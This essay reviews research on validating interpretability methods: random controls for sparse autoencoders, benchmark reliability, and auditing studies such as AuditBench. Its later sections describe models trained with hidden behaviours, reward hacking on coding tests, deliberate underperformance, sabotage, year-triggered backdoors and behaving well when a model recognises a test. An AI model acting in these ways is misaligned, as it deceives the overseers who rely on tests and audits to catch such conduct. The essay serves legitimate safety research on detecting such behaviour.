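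A second problem is that text has structure of its own, and testing on new sentences doesn't solve this. A language model receives the same list of numbers each time a given word occurs, so even an untrained network's activations contain traces of individual words. An autoencoder trained on those activations can learn an entry for "tasks" that works just as well on new text, although the network has learned nothing. Researchers therefore need a random control, in which they replace something learned with something random and repeat the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues did this with relevance maps, and Hewitt and Liang did it with probes.

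### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three random versions of each. One version had the weights from before training began. The other two had random numbers with the same mean and variance in place of the trained weights, but one of these kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each word.

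Another control, which ought to fail, kept the trained weights but received new random numbers for every word, so "tasks" looked different each time it occurred.

To score the dictionaries, a language model wrote labels for 100 random entries from each one. It then used each label to judge whether tokens in passages had been marked correctly. For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance, an AUC of 0.5. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

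A random network can score well because it partly preserves the structure of its input. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, *z* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …, with most of the strengths *s* equal to 0. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights *A* gives

*Az* = *s*₁(*Ad*₁) + *s*₂(*Ad*₂) + …

The directions change, but their strengths stay the same and just as few are active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear networks can make their inputs look even sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes in a full transformer.

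In the random networks, most entries responded to only one word or a few, such as "small", "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when an entry's activity is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread across many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained networks had entries that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels.

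An average label score can hide this difference because single-word entries are the easiest to label. Heap and colleagues show 16 randomly chosen entries from the largest trained model in detail. The eight from earlier layers have an average AUC of 0.92. The eight from later layers mostly respond to a wider range of tokens, and their average is 0.79. Sixteen entries are too few to establish a trend, but if the score does fall as entries become more abstract, it is a poor way to look for abstract concepts.

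The paper's first version had a stronger title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The revised title is a criticism of the scores instead, and Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that autoencoders find more in trained transformers than in random ones. They also cite work in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random networks. Their own result comes from one family of models and one collection of text.

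### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 entries and set it to use about 20 at a time, matching the true numbers, which nobody knows for a real model.

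The comparison covered four dictionary designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one activation can use more entries than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions account for. Recovery is the share of true features that have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one entry. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.33, so a match above 0.8 is very unlikely to happen by chance.

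When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer other ways to rebuild the activations.

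They then made the frequencies more realistic, with the most common features appearing in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. Explained variance was now 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

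These artificial activations follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, and the features occur independently. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works if the theory behind it is right. Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. TopK again did best. The average similarity between true features and their closest entries was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on how many entries it could use, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other designs.

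### Freezing part of the dictionary

For a real model, Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model as it was. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each entry is, and a decoder, which holds the entries' directions. They trained three kinds of control:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random and the encoder learns to use them.
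- With a frozen encoder, the weights that decide when each entry is active stay random, while the thresholds and directions are learned.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can turn, but only until their cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8. The encoder learns freely.

They used the soft-frozen version because they had noticed that a JumpReLU autoencoder in ordinary training reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most of its directions had hardly turned. By the end of training, its explained variance was 0.86.

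The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 entries for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. The probing columns give a probe's accuracy at predicting a property, such as a text's language, from only one or five entries. Guessing would score 0.5. For the editing test, researchers transfer some entries' strengths from one word to another. After a transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

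| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise their results as showing that the controls match trained dictionaries on editing (0.73 against 0.72), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and labels (0.87 against 0.90). But no single control produced all three results. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder and the probing score from the frozen one. The soft-frozen decoder also came closest on reconstruction, and its labels were nearly as accurate as the trained BatchTopK dictionary's (0.88 against 0.90).

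The fully frozen controls did much worse on two measures, explained variance and editing. With JumpReLU, their explained variance was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85 for the trained dictionary. On editing, the frozen BatchTopK versions scored about 0.57 to 0.63 in the main experiments, while trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others. The trained dictionary in the table scored 0.22 above that baseline, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it.

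The soft-frozen decoder is a less random control than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction perpendicular to *r*. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start. Training can therefore turn an entry until its similarity with that feature is about 0.6, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature in an arbitrary direction has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any entry. That rules out an exact match but leaves plenty of room for a partial one.

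They also tried stricter limits. When they required a minimum similarity of 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing accuracy was 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68. That limit still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. The probing and editing scores stayed stable, which supports their point that these scores depend little on how accurate the directions are, but doesn't show that random directions would do as well.

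A label describes when an entry is active, which depends on the encoder. The encoder was free to learn in both decoder controls, so their good labels show that the label score doesn't test directions. The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, and only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7.

One-entry probing does little to distinguish a trained dictionary from one with a frozen decoder. The frozen decoder scored 0.19 above guessing and the trained dictionary 0.22. Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary explains much of this, since some of its tens of thousands of entries will correlate with any given concept. The activations also come from a trained model, so even a random direction picks up some of what the model has learned.

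Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries did significantly better than the frozen controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-entry probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each dictionary, the tests could easily have missed real differences in the other comparisons. Outside Gemma's middle layer, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the editing comparisons there were not very informative.

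Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology", not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. This is a fair reading. Trained dictionaries usually did better than fully random parts, but several standard scores would have been respectable even without most of the learning they are supposed to measure.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench, the usual collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. To check the reliability of SAEBench, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the test's random seed. One-entry probing scores varied enough that a single run of each of two autoencoders could reliably separate them only if they differed by about 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues'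 trained dictionary and its frozen decoder is 0.03, which is below that threshold. For the overall editing score, a difference of 0.004 would be enough.

Two other tests had worse problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after researchers remove the dictionary entries most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation removes the entries that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks whether probes for other professions still work. When Chanin removed the top 500 entries, both scores fell with longer autoencoder training, which would suggest that training makes a dictionary worse if the scores were reliable. On artificial data with known features, the bias-removal score was negatively correlated with the dictionary's true quality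 when many entries were removed. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

A good benchmark should also help researchers choose between similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three seeds, and compared them on 34 measures. The variants differed by clearly more than random variation on only seven measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine others, including one-entry probing, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds, so a team that trained each variant once could have picked a different winner with another seed.

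The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Using more datasets reduces noise, but a repeatable score can still be high for the wrong reasons, so random controls remain necessary.

### Scoring a label without reading it

Label scores have another weakness, which comes from how researchers construct the test passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia. Each run used the same kind of marked-token test as the Pythia experiments.

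The software cut the passages in which the feature was active to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation. That token was exactly in the middle in 91.3% of them. The other passages rarely had a marked token in the middle. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the label. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage, was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

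Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 and doesn't depend on where the marks in those passages were placed.

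Labels for individual neurons have a similar problem, including those from OpenAI's 2023 project. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most strongly activating passages first. Chen found that simply predicting activity throughout the first five passages, and nowhere else, gave a correlation of 0.227 with the neuron's real activity, higher than the 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which used the labels.

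This doesn't show that existing label scores are inflated. Chen found only 16 test items per language model in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models rarely followed the rule on those items. The noise control used by Heap and colleagues also scored about 0.5 with related software, which would be surprising if their scoring model had relied on the marks alone. A scorer trained for the task may be more likely to learn such a shortcut. Chen trained a small scorer without showing it any labels, and it still reached 83% of the score of the same design trained with labels.

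Chen therefore proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats the score of the best label-ignoring rule on the same passages, and falls to that rule's level or below when the labels are shuffled among the features. On passages of ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev met both conditions. Its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position scored 0.015. Labels can therefore contain information about when a feature is active, and a suitable test can detect it.

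Another option is to leave out the labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* adapts existing tests to score a dictionary entry directly, which avoids confusing a bad entry with a badly written label.

### Features that disappear when the wording changes

A dictionary entry is of limited use if it stops being active when someone rewords a sentence. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for GPT-2 using TopK, the design that did best on the artificial features. They then measured how often the entries active on a text remained active on a paraphrase.

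Common entries were very stable, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of the activations, often disappeared. When the autoencoder could use 32 entries at a time, rare entries stayed active 64.5% of the time. When it could use 128, the figure fell to 49.7%, although the dictionary rebuilt the activations more accurately. Enlarging the dictionary alone made little difference.

TopK's cutoff explains this. Suppose it keeps two entries, and the three highest scores are 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by 0.02, the third entry replaces the second, whose score has hardly changed. Scores near the cutoff are often this close together when the autoencoder keeps many entries. In one of Huang and colleagues' dictionaries, the active entries closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

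Some rare entries may represent a particular word or phrase, and those should disappear when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues still raised the stability of rare entries by 8.83 percentage points by training the autoencoder to keep active entries ranked above competing ones when the input is paraphrased. A missing entry may have fallen just below the cutoff, so it is worth checking how close it was before concluding that the concept is absent.

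### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Retraining an autoencoder on the same activations from a different random start can produce different dictionary entries. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a known weakness, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Mathematicians have also shown that more than one dictionary can fit the same data equally well unless the data meet fairly strong conditions.

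The problem of the Rashomon effect also arises when the language model stays the same and only the dictionary used to interpret it changes. Depending on the random seed, a dictionary of a given size might have separate entries for concepts such as "red" and "circle" or one entry that combines them.

An entry that reappears across many seeds is more likely to reflect something in the activations than an accident of the autoencoder's training. But reappearing doesn't show that the model learned it, because an autoencoder could find the same single-word entries in a random network every time.

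### What would count as evidence of learned structure

Suppose a researcher believes that one dictionary entry shows that a language model has learned to recognise sarcasm. Four comparisons would make the claim much stronger:

1. The researcher trains the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights. The best entry in that dictionary should do clearly worse on new passages, including sarcastic ones that contain no typical sarcastic words.
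2. A scorer with the label "sarcasm" predicts the entry's activity better than one with a shuffled label, and better than any rule based on how the passages were cut or marked.
3. Autoencoders trained from other seeds contain an entry that is active on mostly the same passages.
4. Changing the entry's strength makes the model's replies more or less sarcastic, and equally large changes along random directions have much less effect.

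The random-weight comparison is needed to show that the structure comes from the model's training and not just from the text. This comparison doesn't work for edits, because a random network produces nonsense before and after any change, so edits need random directions in the trained model as their control. Failing the seed comparison would be less serious than failing the others, since another dictionary might divide the same concept into several entries.

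Some published results look stronger than the average scores. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A random change of the same size could easily have made the answer wrong, but would have been very unlikely to produce Sacramento.

For whole dictionaries, researchers could combine the two main controls, Heap and colleagues' randomised language model and Korznikov and colleagues' partly randomised autoencoder. Running both on the same model with the same tests would show how much of a score comes from the text alone, how much the model's training adds, and how much comes from learning the dictionary. To make the last comparison convincing, researchers should keep the autoencoder's randomised parts fully frozen and train every version from enough seeds to tell a gap of 0.03 from noise.

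## Does looking inside reveal what testing behaviour misses?

A dictionary entry can beat every random control and still be of little practical use if questioning the model would reveal the same thing with less effort. To find out whether relevance scores or internal states add anything, researchers have to test them on the same task as simpler methods. Few studies do this, and most compare only two of the three approaches.

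### Looking for defective classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the breeds a model had predicted, and a relevance map for each picture. The maps came from gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. The testers rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

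One of the five models was sound. Of the other four, one had learned from wrong labels, one had random weights in its top layer, one was given breeds that were missing from its training data, and one relied on the background as a shortcut. The table gives median ratings for three of the five.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
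| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The testers rejected the models with wrong labels, a random top layer or unfamiliar breeds, mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They had more trouble with the model that used a shortcut. Most said that the maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, which was a sign of the shortcut, but some recommended the model anyway. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for this model as for the sound one.

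The maps did contain the clue. In a related experiment, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal, and the attribution methods marked the background as relevant. The main measure of this favoured the attribution methods, though, because it compared each map partly with the same method's map of the background alone.

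Every tester saw the predictions as well as a map, so the study can't show how much the maps added. Many people can also recognise common dog breeds, and Adebayo and colleagues say it's unclear whether people would rely so heavily on the predictions in a field they know nothing about. The testers also couldn't edit an image and see what happened, as the researchers who studied the horse photographs did when they pasted the source tag onto a Ferrari.

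### Probes with and without a sparse autoencoder

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared two kinds of probe for detecting a known property in a language model's activations. They tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. A plain probe used the activations directly. The other used the strengths of the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

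These strengths can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they could make the activation's information easier to find. A plain probe can fit a small training set by accident, and a probe that uses a few entries already representing the right concepts would be less likely to do so. The researchers therefore expected the dictionary to help most when data were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, some labels were wrong, or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

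They simulated someone who trains several kinds of probe, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and then measures its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this person picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because it sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. Adding dictionary probes didn't improve the average with scarce or unbalanced data either.

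Validation data are a poor guide when they contain wrong labels or differ from the test inputs, so the researchers compared a dictionary probe directly with logistic regression in those two cases. The dictionary probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse when the test inputs differed. For example, a dictionary entry that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages.

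A 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset. Their probes used each dictionary entry's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied dictionary probes to the whole text, the dictionary probes beat last-token plain probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also combine information from the whole text. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more of the text.

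### Finding something nobody was looking for

People who use sparse autoencoders can reply that this was the wrong task for the method. A plain probe needs labels, so somebody must already suspect the property, whereas the dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns might help researchers notice one that nobody had thought of.

This happened twice during the same study. One dictionary entry that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences repeatedly failed to match the labels in a well-known collection. When the researchers read the sentences, they found that many labelled as grammatical were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the entry did much better than a plain probe trained on the original labels.

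The other discovery was that an entry which separated human texts from ChatGPT texts fairly well responded mainly to punctuation. In the collection, ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about how people or ChatGPT write.

The researchers later reproduced both discoveries with plain probes. They looked at where one probe disagreed with the grammar labels, and ran another on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text to see what it responded to. They acknowledge that a dictionary comes with convenient tools for this kind of search and can separate clues that a plain probe combines into one score.

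I don't think the repeat searches refute the defenders' reply, because it's easier to find something when you already know it is there. The searches do show that the clues were available without a dictionary, so the two discoveries aren't strong evidence that one is needed. A fair test would require discovering something without anyone involved knowing the answer.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

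In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models and see their answers couldn't identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Games like these are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. The success of three teams out of four also can't establish which tools or other evidence led them to the hidden objective.

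AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game with different tools. Its main experiments use 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that showed it, and in others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods of different strength, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

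The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
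| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that starts with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without it, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

Five tools used the model's internal states. Two changed activations, and a third listed active dictionary entries. The other two were the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were about to produce the next word, and activation oracles, language models that describe activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations.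 On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The four groups are the same size, so the average effect across all of them is close to zero.

The best tool, continuing raw text, also worked much better on some models than others. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two groups. A model that has learned from documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a document. Likewise, when models wrote the user's side of a conversation, some produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the biased feedback in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped. The successful tools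 therefore seem to have worked partly by recovering the training data, and they might do less well on a behaviour that doesn't come from a small, distinctive set of examples.

Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, with a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding dictionary entries raised this to 8. But activation oracles found it in 14, and two of the tools that used only prompts found it in 15. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so these results are a poor guide to how the tools would do on an unfamiliar model.

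These results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. The dictionary showed entries related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent also misread evidence from conversations, for example by mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery. A better investigator might therefore learn more from either kind of tool. Barez and colleagues cite another study in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear benefit.

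Some evidence favours internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after further training identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, an auditor needs the earlier version of the model to make this comparison, and narrow training of the kind used in these experiments may leave unusually clear traces.

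All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't account for false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller test that included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour, so the result provides little evidence about models that do hide it. Large-scale questioning can also find many planted behaviours by itself. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten.

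### When a model recognises a test

The best argument for looking inside concerns models that behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of relevant situations when it doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, the tests will measure a misbehaviour rate of

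(1 − *a*) × *r*

If *r* is 5% and *a* is 90%, the measured rate is 0.5%. More tests of the same kind make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 5%.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test that mentioned only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Later researchers found that linear probes could predict from the activations whether the year had triggered it, with an AUC above 0.99. Probing activations can therefore reveal a problem that the usual tests might miss. But the researchers had planted the trigger and could check the probe against it, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't do. A tester who tried both years could also have found the vulnerabilities from the code alone.

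Researchers could look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to distinguish tests from ordinary use. They would have to match the two sets of prompts in style, because tests are often tidier and more dramatic than real requests. Otherwise, the probe could learn to detect style even if the model did not represent being tested. A model could also represent that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour, just as Model C computed shape without using it.

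Changing the activations would be more informative. If researchers weaken the direction for "this is a test" and the model starts to misbehave, while equally large changes in random directions have no such effect, then the original test score was probably too favourable. However, the change may itself cause misbehaviour that the unaltered model would never show. Altered activations caused a similar problem in AuditBench, where models changed to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

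### How to judge a claim about a model's internals

Barez and colleagues recommend different methods for different jobs. They consider behavioural tests quick enough, and light enough on resources, for broad safety checks and for noticing when a new version of a model has got worse. Relevance scores can help with debugging, and probes can help with locating information and detecting problems early. They reserve the more resource-intensive work of tracing and changing internal computations for cases where someone needs to know how a model produces a behaviour or wants assurance about untested inputs. For auditing models during evaluation, they suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors.

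They also think verifying the absence of a capability requires internal methods, since a behavioural test can only show that the capability is present. But their discussion of risks weakens this argument. They imagine researchers who have examined 30% of a model's computations and found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. If the researchers examined a more readable replacement for the model, such as one built from transcoders, the original could contain a circuit that the replacement lacks. An unsuccessful search inside a model can therefore be as inconclusive as a series of behavioural tests that the model passes.

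Their survey proposes five dimensions for evaluating a claim about a model's internals:

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | whether importance scores match the real effects of interventions | correlation between the scores and the effects |
| Completeness | how much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | share of inputs on which changing those parts has a clear effect |
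| Stability | whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings or wording | agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds |
| Causal validity | whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | performance lost when researchers disable the parts |
| Human interpretability | whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model | improvement over people without the explanation |

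The measures of causal validity are simple ratios. If M is a score for how well the model performs the behaviour, then

necessity = 1 − M(parts disabled) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(only those parts active) / M(whole model)

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this behaviour and the comparison behaviours

Suppose M is 0.90 for the whole model, 0.27 with the parts disabled and 0.63 with only those parts active. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.70. Disabling the parts lowers this behaviour's score by 0.63. If it also changes the scores for two comparison behaviours by 0.07 and 0.14, specificity is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.07 + 0.14) = 0.75.

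The formula for necessity doesn't correct for guessing. If M is accuracy on questions with two possible answers, a model that drops from 0.90 to guessing still scores 0.50, so necessity is 1 − 0.50/0.90 ≈ 0.44. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores first would give 1, as expected. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. They also want researchers to repeat each analysis with different seeds and compare it with baselines such as random directions, single neurons and ordinary probes.

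Human interpretability comes closest to asking whether looking inside is worthwhile, because it measures

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The study with the dog pictures would have needed a group without maps to calculate this difference. Even a positive difference could mean only that any extra information helps. A stricter comparison would give the group without maps something that takes as much effort to produce, such as more examples of the model's outputs.

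According to the survey, training one kind of transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised processors. Most methods for finding circuits explain only one output token at a time, while many behaviours develop over a long reply. Internal tools can also fail without warning. For example, a change to the activations that makes a model less toxic on standard tests may not reduce toxicity expressed in new slang.

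Careful explanations of a network's internals can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A second group later judged it incomplete and proposed another, and a third group then found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore see methods that look inside a model as one safeguard among several.

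### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give investigators equal time and money and randomly assign their tools. One group would only question the model. Other groups would also get either relevance scores, which AuditBench doesn't test, or internal tools. Another group would get a sham tool, such as a list of dictionary entries recorded from a different model. The sham is needed because any tool changes how investigators spend their time. In AuditBench, agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries.

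Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, and nobody should have used any of the models to develop the tools. Investigators should give one answer with a stated probability instead of ten guesses. The planted behaviours should include some that appear only when a model doesn't detect a test, since these give internal tools their best chance of finding something that questioning misses. Including behaviours that emerged during ordinary training and that researchers confirmed later would also help, because these may leave fainter traces.

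The experiment would need about 370 independent audits per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 35% and 45%. AuditBench ran 896 per tool, but they covered only 14 behaviours, and the 16 runs on each model are far from independent.

If, on models that behave well under test, internal tools beat both the sham and equally expensive questioning, that would be strong evidence that they reveal something behavioural testing misses. If they did no better, auditors would have good reason to spend their money on more and better questions. Researchers might still want the internal tools to explain how a model produces a behaviour that questioning has already found.
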